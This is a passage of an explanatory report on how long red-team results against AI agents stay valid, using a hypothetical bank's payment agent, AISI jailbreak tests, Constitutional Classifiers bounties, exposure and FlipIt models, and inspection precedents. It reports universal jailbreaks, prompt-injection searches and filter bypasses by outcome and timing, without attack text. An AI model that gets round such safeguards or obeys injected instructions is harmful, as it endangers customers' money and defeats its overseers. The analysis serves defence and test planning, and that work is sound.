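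The time it takes to find a jailbreak also depends on the kind of request. AISI often found jailbreaks much faster outside biological misuse, which is one of the most heavily defended areas. Developers can block questions about pathogens without annoying many customers, but they can't simply block payments by a bank's agent, because making payments is its job. If a jailbreak took seven hours to find in a biology test, the bank shouldn't assume that one for its agent would take as long.

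AISI has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested, including in 2026. AISI took six hours to develop one for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request in the test, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify the final version. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) also reports six hours for the newest ChatGPT, probably from the same test. Seven hours for biological requests in 2025 and six for cyber requests in 2026 are not enough to show a trend.

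Before releasing the next model, GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours (about 80 years on one GPU) to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. Penligent, a company that sells security tools, reports from OpenAI's system card that a small team of experts at AISI still found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. Penligent also reports that OpenAI blocked the specific attacks, and that AISI expected further red-teaming to find similar ones.

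GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, resists attacks better than its predecessor. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests on the company's own set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that resistance to indirect prompt injection rose from 96.23% to 99.79% per query. If queries were independent, an attacker would now need about 330 of them for an even chance of at least one success, up from about 18.

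OpenAI tests Astra for prompt injection with an automated attacker called GPT-Red, and trains it against the same kind of attacker. Research on image classifiers suggests that such training gives real robustness, but only to the sorts of attack used in it. OpenAI's jailbreak tests handle this problem better, because half of their fixed prompts come from an attacking model that was kept out of the training. The fixed prompts alone would still have been weak evidence, because OpenAI designed them to break its older models, so a newer model was likely to do better on them. But OpenAI also runs adaptive attackers that respond to Astra's answers over several turns, and it counts the defence as successful only if it survives every attempt in the attacker's budget. Astra improved on earlier models in these adaptive tests too.

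### Defences in layers

A deployed product rarely relies on a single defence. OpenAI combines a model trained to refuse, classifiers that monitor for misuse, and later work to detect and disrupt threats. The bank could add a payment limit, a fraud check and a person who approves large transfers. Nasr and colleagues mostly tested defences one at a time, on benchmarks, so their figures don't measure how often an attacker would get past all of a product's defences together. Astra's jailbreak results don't measure this either, because OpenAI switched off the other safeguards to test the model alone.

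If a filter stops 90% of a fixed list of attacks, the model refuses 90% of the same list, and the two fail independently, only 1% of the attacks get through both. This calculation doesn't apply to an adaptive attacker, who looks for messages that both layers miss. Such messages may be fairly easy to find if the filter and the model learned from similar examples.

The 2025 experiments include a small test of combining defences. The search succeeded in 96% of scenarios against MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama-3.3-70B trained to resist injections, and in 61% against ordinary Llama with the PIGuard filter. With both defences together, it succeeded in 64%, so by this measure the trained model added nothing to the filter. But successful attacks needed more queries, with a median of 93 instead of 45, so the second layer may have slowed attacks without preventing them.

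These layers are all language models or classifiers that have to recognise an attack in text. A payment limit enforced by ordinary software doesn't have to recognise the attack, so a fraudster can't get past it by rewording the invoice. Nasr and colleagues also left out agents that decide which functions to call before they read any untrusted material, because the attacks would have been certain to fail in most of the scenarios. They note that such agents can do only some kinds of task. If such an agent has already decided to pay one invoice, the invoice's text can't make it send a second payment, but the agent could presumably still take the wrong account number from the invoice.

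Dziemian and colleagues likewise recommend limiting what agents can do and preventing untrusted text from influencing which actions they take. The bank's red team should therefore report how much money it could move, as well as whether it got past the filter. A team that gets past the filter but can't move more than £50 has found a much smaller problem than one that empties an account.

### Would an ordinary attacker get through?

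Nasr and colleagues give their attacker more computing power than fraudsters have. They take their standard from cryptography, where a good cipher is secure because breaking it would take more computation than anyone can manage. A defence that fails after a day on a rented GPU cluster falls far short of that standard, so they don't want to call it robust. Such a defence might still keep out most of the people who attack banks.

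Some attackers may have less skill or information than the researchers who test these defences. AISI expects that a novice would take far longer to develop a jailbreak like the one that took its experts seven hours. Nasr and colleagues think filters are worth having because they block unsophisticated attackers. When their search attacked a filter, it also received the filter's confidence score after each attempt. A fraudster might not have that score, since a bank has no reason to show it to anyone.

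But the attacks in the study usually needed far fewer than the 800 queries the search could make per scenario. The median was between 13 and 110, depending on the model and defence. If the bank locks an account after 50 refusals, an attack that takes 110 tries requires only three accounts. These medians leave out the scenarios in which the search failed, which makes the defences look weaker than they were. With Spotlighting on GPT-5 Mini, the reported median is 73.5 queries, but the search failed in more than half of the scenarios, so the median over all of them is more than 800. Including the failures makes little difference for Gemini 2.5 Pro, because the search nearly always succeeded.

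Ordinary attackers can also reuse attacks that other people have discovered. In the Gray Swan contest, a single participant contributed the most widely useful family of attacks, which worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes of wording. AISI's 10-minute jailbreak was quick because the experts used a weakness that was already public. An attack can therefore become much easier once somebody publishes it, and a bank that measures only the effort needed to discover one will overestimate its protection. Automation may make discovery easier too. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

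Attackers outside the laboratory have adapted to defences since the early days of these products. Around the release of GPT-3.5, developers found that a short instruction in the system prompt could sometimes stop a model from leaking information. According to Nasr and colleagues, attackers quickly learned to cancel it with an instruction of their own. The episode shows that real attackers respond to safeguards, but this defence was too weak to show how much effort they would put into defeating a strong one. Researchers and contestants, who had publications or prizes to gain, carried out the other attacks described here. A criminal who could steal from a bank's customers has at least as much reason to keep trying, but also risks prison and may lose their account after a few suspicious messages.

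The objection is therefore strongest when the attacker needs rare skills, gets little feedback and can't practise elsewhere. The bank can create some of these conditions, for example by limiting feedback with the same bland refusal whatever triggered it. It can't stop a fraudster from practising on another company's model or copying an attack that an expert has published.

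## How quickly does a red-team result go out of date?

A red-team report can go out of date as soon as the bank acts on it. If the team found flaws in March and the bank repaired them in April, the team has not tested the repaired agent.

Apart from repairs to the system, red-team results also go out of date because attackers learn, their tools improve, and the stakes rise as the bank uses the agent for more tasks. The bank's engineers keep a change log, a dated record of what they alter, but it doesn't cover what attackers have learned or how their tools have improved.

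The log should list every new version of the system prompt, the filters and the agent's functions. It may miss a change of permissions, because another department may control the agent's accounts. It will almost certainly miss changes in the agent's data, such as the new invoices it reads every day. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) points out that retrieved documents, stored memories and tool outputs can all steer an AI system without anyone breaking into it.

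If the bank rents its model, the log may also miss changes to the model. Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Assurance* that providers don't always say what they changed when they update hosted models, and that they retire versions within 12 to 18 months. Their example is a travel assistant instructed to recommend non-stop flights first. After a quiet update, it sometimes ignores the instruction without producing an error, and the company finds out weeks later. This seems to be an illustration, not a documented incident. But a bank's agent could likewise start ignoring a security instruction, and customers would have no reason to complain until money went missing.

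The change may not show in the model's name either. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, describes tests on two checkpoints (saved versions) of Claude Mythos Preview. In three of ten attempts, the newer one completed a simulated network attack that no model had completed before. The test measured skill at attacking, not resistance to attack, but it shows how much a model can change under the same name.

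The log doesn't record what attackers learn. The bank can look for signs of it in refused messages and fraud reports, but it can't see anyone practising on another company's model. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies said that over two years of testing, his team had developed more sophisticated attacks each time the defenders made progress. The log doesn't record better attack tools either, although the bank can read about many of them in the news.

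The log may record only some of the changes that make a successful attack more harmful. Suppose that in March the agent served 2,000 customers and could pay out at most £50 at a time, and that by August it serves 400,000 and can pay out up to £1,000 at a time. The log will show the new limit, but the growth in customers will be in the business figures, which the security team may never read.

### Exposure between tests

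A simple model shows how the interval between tests affects the bank's exposure. Suppose working attacks appear at random, at an average rate of λ per month. Suppose also that a test every T months finds all of them and the bank blocks them immediately. The agent is exposed whenever at least one working attack has not been blocked.

The chance that no attack has appeared t months after a test is e^(−λt). Averaging this over the T months until the next test gives the share of time when the agent is safe, (1 − e^(−λT))/(λT). The expected share of time exposed is therefore:

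1 − (1 − e^(−λT))/(λT)

If one new attack appears every six months on average, λ is 1/6 per month. The agent is then exposed 83% of the time with a test every three years, 57% with yearly tests and 8% with monthly tests. That is 30 months of exposure in a three-year cycle and about two and a half days in a monthly cycle.

Testing every year instead of every three years triples the number of tests but still leaves the agent exposed more than half the time. When tests are frequent, the exposed share is close to λT/2, so halving the interval roughly halves the exposure. To reduce the exposed share to 5%, the bank would have to test about every 19 days.

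In practice, repairs take time and red teams miss some attacks. If a repair takes R months, the safe share is multiplied by e^(−λR), as long as the bank finishes each repair before the next test. If a test finds each open attack with probability q, missed attacks accumulate, and an average of λT(1 − q)/q remain open after each round of repairs. The safe share is then also multiplied by e^(−λT(1 − q)/q). The table gives the share of time exposed, again with one new attack every six months.

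| Test interval | Perfect tests, instant repair | Repair takes a month | Test misses one attack in five | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three years | 83% | 86% | 96% | 97% |
| One year | 57% | 63% | 74% | 78% |
| One month | 8% | 22% | 12% | 25% |

A bank that tests yearly gains more from a better red team than from faster repairs, because an attack the team misses remains usable for at least another year. If the bank tests monthly, it has another chance to find the attack within about a month, so slow repairs do more harm than missed attacks.

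The six-month figure is an assumption, and the results depend heavily on it. If attacks appeared every three months, yearly tests would leave the agent exposed 75% of the time, up from 57%. The model also assumes attacks appear at random times, whereas real ones probably come in bunches, for example after someone publishes a new method. If they came in groups of three, 18 months apart on average, there would be as many attacks as with the six-month figure, but yearly tests would leave the agent exposed 27% of the time.

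The least realistic assumption is that repairs close every attack, since a repair that blocks one prompt injection may leave its variants working. On the other hand, an update to the AI model may break some attacks by accident. The mathematical model also leaves out attackers who know the test dates and plan around them. "Exposed" means only that a working attack exists, and the bank's losses would be very different if thousands of people knew of it rather than one cautious person.

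### A defence that lasted five days in public

In early 2025 Anthropic published two tests of a defence called Constitutional Classifiers. These are models that monitor users' messages and the main model's answers, and block harmful content. Anthropic trains them on examples that a model generates from a written list of permitted and forbidden content.

In the earlier test, described in *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively took part. The researchers offered a bounty of up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants spent more than 3,000 hours over two months, with a central estimate of 4,720. Nobody got all ten answers with a single jailbreak.

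The prototype achieved this partly by refusing about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, too much for any commercial service. Anthropic then built a version that added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. On 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts, this version cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025).

Anthropic opened a revised version of the system to the public from 3 to 10 February 2025, and 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. No one got through all eight in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh days. One of them used a universal jailbreak, and another used one that was borderline universal.

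The later result doesn't necessarily mean that the strong bounty result soon went out of date, because the systems and test conditions differed. The revised system had smaller classifiers, a different list of forbidden content and a far lower refusal rate. In the public demonstration, an automatic grader told people immediately whether an answer counted, while most bounty participants got feedback once and then one more try. Anthropic also added cash prizes on the third day of the demonstration.

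The results don't show that the revised version was weaker. If both systems were equally hard to break per hour, and exactly one universal jailbreak was going to turn up in the combined 8,420 hours, there was a 44% chance that it would turn up in the public demonstration. If the borderline jailbreak is counted too, the chance that both would turn up there was 19%. The bounty's clean result was too weak as evidence to rule out the jailbreak found in February.

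People also tend to credit a clean result to a defence in general, instead of to the version that was attacked. A year later, Anthropic summarised the history as a bug bounty in which people found one universal jailbreak. That summary seems to merge the two exercises.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that later tests found another 13 vulnerabilities, all high-risk, in the older design, which checks inputs and outputs separately. Each let testers get substantial answers to more than five of eight target questions. Four worked on all eight, and these took an average of 27 hours' work to find. Anthropic redesigned the system so that a classifier checks each answer together with the question.

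A red-team result can mislead even when it is new. Participants in the bounty on an intermediate version of the new design found no jailbreak that worked on every question, but experts outside the bounty did, although they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

Anthropic reported in January 2026 that red-teamers had found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak in 198,000 attempts on the final version. At the older design's rate, that many attempts would have uncovered 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The final version is therefore probably better, but the evidence isn't overwhelming, and its 1,700 hours of red-teaming are well below the prototype's total. In February 2026, AISI announced what it believes is the first automated technique to succeed against Constitutional Classifiers. The prototype's red-teamers could use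 other language models, but they didn't have this technique.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Within three days, the US government had learned that Amazon researchers could get past the model's safeguards to find software vulnerabilities. The government imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone. Anthropic restored it on 1 July with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, according to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

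Anthropic considers the bypass minor because weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. It also says that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and judged both extremely strong. The case still provides rough values for the exposure model. A reportable bypass appeared within three days of release, and the repaired model took 19 days to return, although part of that delay was political. The Decoder also reports that the new filter rejects harmless programming tasks more often. Anyone who measured Fable 5's performance on ordinary coding before the suspension would therefore need to measure it again.

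### Better tools for attackers

AISI also tracks how well AI models carry out cyber attacks without human help. It measures each task's length by the time a human expert would need, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. In February 2026, AISI estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, separately estimated 5.7 months using a 50% success rate, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

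If growth continued steadily, the length of task would multiply between one red-team exercise and the next as follows.

| Doubling time | Monthly tests | Yearly tests | Three-yearly tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.7 months (AISI, February 2026) | 1.16 | 6 | 200 |
| 5.7 months (Lyptus) | 1.13 | 4 | 80 |
| 8 months (AISI, November 2025) | 1.09 | 3 | 23 |

For example, AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do 16-minute tasks. Six times that is about an hour and a half, and 200 times is more than 50 hours. AISI's two estimates in the three-year column, made three months apart, differ by a factor of nine, which shows how unreliable such projections are.

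This calculation doesn't predict how often attacks will succeed. Being able to handle tasks six times as long doesn't mean a tool will break into six times as many banks. AISI's tasks cover only some of the skills that a real attack needs, and its simulated networks have no active defences. The tasks also don't measure skill at prompt injection, so the trend matters most for the ordinary software around the bank's agent.

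The measured pace of AI progress also depends partly on the test's design. AISI limits each model to 2.5 million tokens per task so that results are comparable over time, and says this understates what the newest models can do. AISI later reported that raising such limits changes how fast frontier models appear to improve.

Newer models have already exceeded the February trend. Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's longest tasks on every attempt. Each task would take an expert at least eight hours. AISI doesn't yet know whether this is a one-off jump or a faster trend. The European Systemic Risk Board has also warned about faster exploits.

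A fraudster may not have access to the best closed models, whose providers can block suspicious users. But AISI found that by July 2026 the leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run privately, were only four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. A bank that tests each March should therefore expect open-weight models to match that month's best closed models on these tasks before its next test. The next red team will also have better tools, but until it starts work the bank is relying on a test that used the old ones.

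### Which changes should void a result?

The bank can't commission a new red-team exercise after every prompt edit, and it doesn't need to, because most changes affect only some of the report's claims. Allahbakhsh and colleagues say a test report should describe what the attacker could do, what behaviour resulted, and how often or under what conditions the attack worked. With this record, the bank can check each change against the claims it could affect.

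Before giving the agent a new function or a wider permission, the bank should stop relying on the related red-team results. If the agent could previously pay only existing payees and can now add new ones, the red team's failure in March to make it send money to a stranger is now only weak evidence that an attacker would fail. The bank should test the new function together with the old ones, because the danger may come from the combination.

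Replacing the model should void every claim that relies on the model to recognise an attack. A payment limit in ordinary software doesn't rely on the model, so the evidence for it remains valid if nobody has changed that software. But the bank should define "ordinary software" carefully, because a change to the code around a model could break a defence even if the model stays the same. In the bounty on Anthropic's prototype, one apparent universal jailbreak turned out to exploit an error in the code around the classifiers, which let through up to 128 tokens after a classifier had flagged the answer.

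Badagi and colleagues recommend rerunning all tests whenever the model changes, and not deploying the new version until it matches the old results. They also recommend trying the new model with the old prompts before changing the prompts, so that the cause of any failure is clear. A good place to start is with attacks that the bank has already defended against. If one of them works again, the bank has learned with little effort that the old result no longer holds. Even if none works, the new model has passed only a static test, and skilled people still need to attack it.

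When the bank edits the prompt, rerunning the old attacks is a reasonable minimum. The bank could reserve human testing for edits to instructions about payments or customers' identity, and for any edit after which an old attack gets further than before.

Silent updates are harder to handle because the bank doesn't know when to test. Badagi and colleagues suggest running the tests daily and sending an alert when scores fall by more than 5% over seven days. That threshold suits gradual loss of quality, but it is too lenient for security, where one newly successful attack on the payment function should void the claim. The bank could also ask its supplier to fix the model version by contract and give notice before changing it.

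Some triggers come from outside the bank. When somebody publishes an attack on a similar agent, the bank should try it promptly and, if the attack fails, ask a tester to adapt it. Anthropic is drafting criteria with Amazon, Microsoft and Google for ranking jailbreaks by severity. The criteria cover how much capability the attacker gains, how many tasks the jailbreak works on, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. The last two are probably the most useful for the bank, since its attackers want money more than new capabilities. The bank shouldn't wait for the March exercise to deal with an attack that works first time and is available online.

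Raising the payment limit from £50 to £1,000 doesn't make any of March's 300 failed attempts succeed. But the board accepted the remaining risk when a successful attack cost £50, so it needs to decide again whether to accept it. It should also raise its estimate of attackers' effort, because a larger prize justifies more hours of work.

Attackers' skills and tools improve gradually, with no obvious point at which to retest, so claims about effort need an expiry date. The security chief's claim about a fraudster who spends 600 hours covers six months, from the end of March to the end of September. At AISI's February pace, the length of cyber task that a model can complete would grow about 2.4-fold in that time. The claim should state which tools the fraudster has, because 600 hours in September may achieve much more than 600 hours in March.

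## Does it help attackers to know when the tests take place?

Knowing the test dates helps attackers, but long gaps between tests help them more. Suppose fraudsters know that the bank's red team tests every March and that the bank makes repairs in April. A fraudster who finds a new attack in May can expect to use it for eleven months, so he can take small amounts that nobody notices. If he finds it in February, the April repairs are close, so he should take as much as he can straight away. The exposure formula left out this kind of planning.

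*FlipIt* (Van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) models the problem as a game in which a defender and an attacker compete for control of a resource, such as a password or a server. Each player has a button that takes control of the resource and a light that flashes after a press if the other player had control. Neither can see the other's presses, so pressing the button is the only way to find out who had control. A player's score is the time spent in control minus a penalty for every press, including presses made while already in control.

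In the bank's case, the resource is the agent. The attacker presses his button by developing an attack that works, and the bank presses its button by resetting the agent, meaning it tests the agent and closes whatever hole the attacker was using.

### Fixed dates and random dates

The bank could choose its first date at random and then reset the agent at a fixed interval. Van Dijk and colleagues prove that this schedule beats every schedule that resets equally often on average but draws each gap at random from the same distribution. The proof applies to an attacker who keeps to his own schedule and learns nothing during the game.

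If a bank resets its AI agent exactly every 12 months, an attacker who takes control at a random moment keeps it for six months on average. If a reset is equally likely on any day and the gaps average 12 months, he keeps control for 12 months on average, because random gaps vary in length and he is more likely to strike during a long one.

Fixed test dates work badly once the attacker learns them, which he can do without seeing a timetable. In one version of the game, a player who presses also learns when the opponent last pressed, so an attacker can soon work out a regular schedule.

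Suppose the bank resets the agent every δ days, and each attack costs the attacker as much as k days of control are worth to him. He attacks just after each reset and keeps control until the next. In each cycle he gains δ days of control and pays k, so his net gain per day is:

(δ − k)/δ = 1 − k/δ

If k is 30 and the bank resets the agent every 365 days, the attacker nets 0.92 days of control per day, and the bank controls the agent for almost no time. With a reset every 30 days he breaks even, so only more frequent resets deter him.

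Random dates take away the benefit of learning the schedule. If a reset is equally likely on any day, the attacker can't use the date of the last one to predict the next. Van Dijk and colleagues show that the attacker's best response is then to attack at regular intervals, or to give up if resets come at least once every k days on average.

The table applies their formulas to an attack that breaks even after 30 days of control. It gives the attacker's net gain per day if he times the attack as well as his information allows.

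| Average gap between resets | Fixed dates, known to the attacker | Random dates | Fixed dates, but he knows only the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three years | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| One year | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| 90 days | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| 60 days | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 30 days | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With yearly resets, random dates cut the attacker's net gain from 0.92 to 0.62 and give the bank control of the agent about 20% of the time instead of none. This helps, but the attacker still controls the agent the rest of the time. Resets every four weeks would make the attack unprofitable even if the bank published the dates.

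Random dates also have drawbacks. At 60 days, an attacker who couldn't discover the fixed dates would only break even, whereas random dates give him a profit of 0.19. Some resets are also wasted because they come soon after the previous one. If the gaps average a year, about one in twelve is shorter than a month, and one in seven is longer than two years. Van Dijk and colleagues suggest waiting a fixed time after each reset, then a random time before the next. In their simulations, this raised the defender's score by 15% to 140% compared with purely random dates.

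Frequent resets are worthwhile only if they are cheap. If the bank resets the agent just often enough to deter the attacker, its score is one minus the ratio of its cost per reset to the attacker's cost per attack. For example, if a reset costs the equivalent of 20 days of control and an attack costs 30, the score is one third. If a reset costs more than an attack, deterrence costs the bank more than control is worth. Van Dijk and colleagues therefore recommend designing systems that are cheap to restore, such as virtual machines that engineers can rebuild from a clean copy. A red-team exercise that occupies skilled people for four weeks is a very expensive way to reset an agent.

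### What the game leaves out

In FlipIt, pressing the button always restores control, but a red-team test doesn't fix anything by itself. If the bank's team finds the fraudster's attack in March but the bank doesn't repair the flaw, the attack still works in May. If the team misses the attack, the bank won't know there is anything to repair. The figures in the table assume that every test finds the attack in use and every repair works, so they overstate how much periodic red-teaming helps.

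The game also hides the defender's moves, whereas anybody with an account can try the bank's agent on any day. A fraudster whose attack stops working knows at once that the bank has changed something. Van Dijk and colleagues note that passwords have the same weakness, since a thief can detect a reset by trying to log in. If checking costs nothing, the fraudster can start on a new attack straight after each reset, whether the dates are fixed or random. His net gain is again 1 − k/δ, where δ is now the average gap between resets, so random dates lose their advantage. *Defending Against Stealthy Attacks on Multiple Nodes with Limited Resources* (2015) studies a related game in which the attacker can observe everything the defender does. In that game, defending at regular intervals and attacking at random are best responses to each other.

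How long control lasts may not matter much to a thief either. Van Dijk and colleagues intend the game for attackers who want lasting control of a system rather than a single success. A fraudster who can empty accounts in an afternoon hardly cares whether the next reset is 10 or 300 days away.

Keeping the date secret would still help the bank if its staff watch for real attackers during the test, which is a separate job from the red team's. Staff may examine refused messages and odd payments more closely than usual during those four weeks, and a fraudster who knows the date can wait until they are over.

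### Checks on people who must follow rules

Surprise is much more valuable when the people being inspected could break a rule between visits. Game theorists study this situation as an inspection game. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces the field to work on arms control in the 1960s and describes later uses in auditing and environmental monitoring.

Suppose the bank requires its product team to keep the agent's filter on a strict setting. The strict setting annoys customers, and loosening it would save the team £10,000 a month in complaints. If the security department catches the team, it cuts the team's budget by £90,000. With a probability p of a check in any month, loosening the filter brings an expected gain of:

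£10,000 × (1 − p) − £90,000 × p

The expected profit from cheating is zero when p, the chance of a check in any given month, is 10%, which is little more than one check a year. Any higher chance makes cheating unprofitable. But if the check always comes in March, the team can tighten the filter in March and loosen it for the other eleven months.

Choosing one random date each year isn't quite enough. If the check comes in February, the team knows there won't be another until January. The security department would do better to decide at random each month whether to check, so that a recent check doesn't rule out another one soon.

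The product team follows the rules because the bank can punish it. Fraudsters aren't bound by those rules, and a red team that breaks into the agent doesn't catch or fine them. Checks once a year on average might therefore come close to keeping the product team honest without deterring fraudsters, who respond only to how hard the agent is to attack and to the risk that the bank or the police will catch them.

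Staff may also behave differently during a test, without breaking any rule, because they have prepared for it. The bank's board would then receive a report on an agent that was better defended than usual. Nuclear plants and airports provide the best evidence of how much this matters.

### Nuclear plants with a year's notice

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tests commercial nuclear plants with mock armed attacks, called force-on-force exercises. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2003), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the reports on 80 exercises held from 1991 to September 2001. Each plant had an exercise about once every eight years, with up to 12 months' notice.

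Plants needed the notice to arrange a second team of guards, who would protect the plant from real attackers while the first team fought the mock ones. But many plants also used the time to add guards, barriers and defensive positions, or give their guards extra training. The reports recorded such preparations in at least 45 of the 80 exercises.

| Defences used in the exercise | Exercises | Plant failed to defeat the attackers at least once |
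|---|---|---|
| Stronger than usual | 45 | 10 (22%) |
| As in the security plan | 35 | 19 (54%) |

Chance alone would rarely produce a difference this large. But the plants chose whether to prepare, and the ones that did may have been better run anyway. The records were also incomplete, which may have made the difference look smaller than it was. An NRC official told GAO that 52 of the first 55 exercises used more guards than the security plan required, by an average of 80%. If that is correct, at least seven of the 35 plants in the bottom row had extra guards.

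After the exercise, a plant could send the extra guards home, because the NRC could hold it only to its security plan, which didn't include them. The official accepted that the exercises revealed little about security on ordinary days.

Advance notice made these tests easier, but they would have been weak even if unannounced. The mock attackers were off-duty guards and plant managers with no training in terrorist tactics, and they carried rubber guns. Some had an interest in seeing the plant win.

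In November 2000 the NRC stopped plants from adding guards, barriers or defensive positions for an exercise. It suspended the programme after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Only eight exercises had taken place under the new rule by then, too few for a useful comparison.

The US Department of Energy, which tests its own nuclear sites, had a different solution. It also gave up to a year's notice and let a site improve its defences beforehand, but any improvement became part of the site's security plan, and inspectors came back to check that it was still there. The department's rules called for an exercise every year, and its officials told GAO that this helped to maintain standards because the next one was always soon. This arrangement uses sites' desire to pass the test to get lasting improvements, but it doesn't show how strong a site's defences were before it was given notice.

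By late 2004, the NRC had fully introduced a redesigned programme with more realistic attacks and a tougher assumed threat. According to an NRC fact sheet, inspectors evaluate each site every three years, and plants hold their own exercises in the years between. The NRC still gives advance notice, for safety and logistics. GAO's *Nuclear Power Plants*, a later review, recommended that the NRC look for further artificial features to remove. The NRC carried out 18 force-on-force inspections in 2023, according to an NRC announcement, but it keeps the details of its security findings secret, so outsiders can't repeat GAO's comparison to find out whether preparation still affects the results.

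### Airport tests that screeners recognised

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) sends undercover testers through US airports with guns and simulated bombs, and the screeners are not supposed to know about the tests. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) could examine how well the secrecy held because two kinds of team ran the same test scenarios. Local teams were TSA staff at the airport and testers they had recruited nearby, while headquarters teams travelled in from elsewhere.

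GAO calculated detection rates from about 12,000 tests in the 2017 financial year and 3,600 in the first half of 2018. In each of the three half-years, checkpoint screeners caught a smaller share of threat items when headquarters teams carried them than when other testers did, and the gap exceeded the limit TSA had set for reliable results. The rates are classified. For checked baggage, the gap stayed within the limit, perhaps because those screeners never meet the tester.

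GAO's auditors also watched some of the tests. At one airport, the official in charge of local testing stood at the checkpoint during the test, as usual. At another, a screener said staff often recognised a test because the testers always used the same bag. Screeners passed every local test the auditors watched, but failed a good number of the headquarters tests.

Recognition probably doesn't explain the whole gap. About 80 local teams assembled their own simulated bombs and test bags, and some of these may have been easier to spot. Headquarters testers also had more training.

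TSA had known since 2015 that local results might be too good, because screeners did worse that year when a contractor repeated the local teams' tests. New guidance in December 2016 and January 2017 told local teams to vary the time of day and the day of the month, and not to recruit testers from the airport under test. Varying the dates can't help much, though, if screeners recognise the test bag. The gap between local and contractor results generally narrowed from late 2017 to early 2018, but at checkpoints it remained above TSA's limit.

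TSA's inspection office, which runs separate covert tests, takes stricter precautions. It warns the airport's security director only moments before testing begins, tests several checkpoints at the same time and leaves after one round. Its managers told GAO that once the screeners at one checkpoint know about a test, nobody can reliably stop the news from reaching the other checkpoints. The bank's red team would have a similar problem, because its exercise lasts four weeks and the staff who monitor the agent may notice it in the first week.

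Better secrecy didn't get the weaknesses repaired. The inspection office submitted nine vulnerabilities from covert tests to a repair process that TSA had set up in 2015. By September 2018, TSA had formally resolved none of them through that process, and in some cases it had taken up to seven months to decide which office was responsible. GAO's *Transportation Security* (2008) had already concluded that TSA could do more about the vulnerabilities its covert tests found. In FlipIt, these tests would count as resets, even though they left the same vulnerabilities open to the next attacker.

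### Secret dates or shorter gaps?

The main harm to the bank from predictable dates is that the test may overstate how secure the agent usually is. The bank can reduce this by hiding the date from the people who run the filter and monitor payments, as some tests of banks' conventional systems already do. A few managers would still have to know, so that they could stop the exercise if it endangered customers' money. The bank could also compare the agent's settings during the test with those from a month earlier and make any last-minute improvement permanent, which would work even if somebody leaked the date.

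Long gaps between tests also harm the bank, because a new attack keeps working until the next test even if the dates stay secret. Completely random dates would make this worse, because some gaps would be very long. In the earlier exposure model, if the test were equally likely to fall on any day, still averaging one a year, the share of time exposed would rise from 57% to 67%. To shorten the exposure, the bank has to test more often.

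Varying the gaps between tests slightly and randomly gives the bank most of the surprise without the long gaps. Suppose each gap is equally likely to be anywhere from 10 to 14 months. The staff can't tell in which of four months the test will come, and an attack that appears at a random moment lasts 6.1 months on average instead of 6. A fraudster would still know he is safe from the red team for the first ten months after each test.

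## How do banks run periodic attack tests, and what have the tests found?

Large banks in Europe already undergo periodic red-team tests on their live systems, each overseen by a regulator. The UK's programme, CBEST, reached its tenth anniversary in 2024, according to the Bank of England, which runs it with the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority. CBEST uses threat-led penetration testing (TLPT), in which specialists work out who is likely to attack a particular firm and how, and a red team then imitates those attackers. An ordinary penetration test often looks for flaws in a single system, while TLPT also covers the firm's staff and procedures, so it can show whether an attacker could get from a phishing email to the payment system and whether anybody would notice along the way.

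The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) gives EU authorities a common method for such tests, so that a bank operating in several countries doesn't face incompatible methods. (TIBER stands for threat intelligence-based ethical red teaming.) Each country decides whether to adopt it. Because the tests take so much staff time and money, the ECB doesn't expect banks to have them too often, and it calls three years between tests the norm. The interval is therefore based on the resources a test requires, not on an estimate of how long its result stays valid.

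The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) of December 2022 built on TIBER-EU and made TLPT compulsory for important financial firms. These firms must test at least every three years, though a firm's supervisor can ask it to test more or less often, depending on its risks and circumstances. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), in force since July 2025, sets out the detailed rules.

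### From notification to remediation plan

The supervisor first decides which firms need a test. The default list includes banks that regulators class as systemically important, payment firms that handled more than €150 billion of transactions in each of the past two years, and several other kinds of large institution. The supervisor can exempt a firm whose risks or importance don't justify a test, and can add others. Suppose the bank with the customer-service agent is in the EU and on the list.

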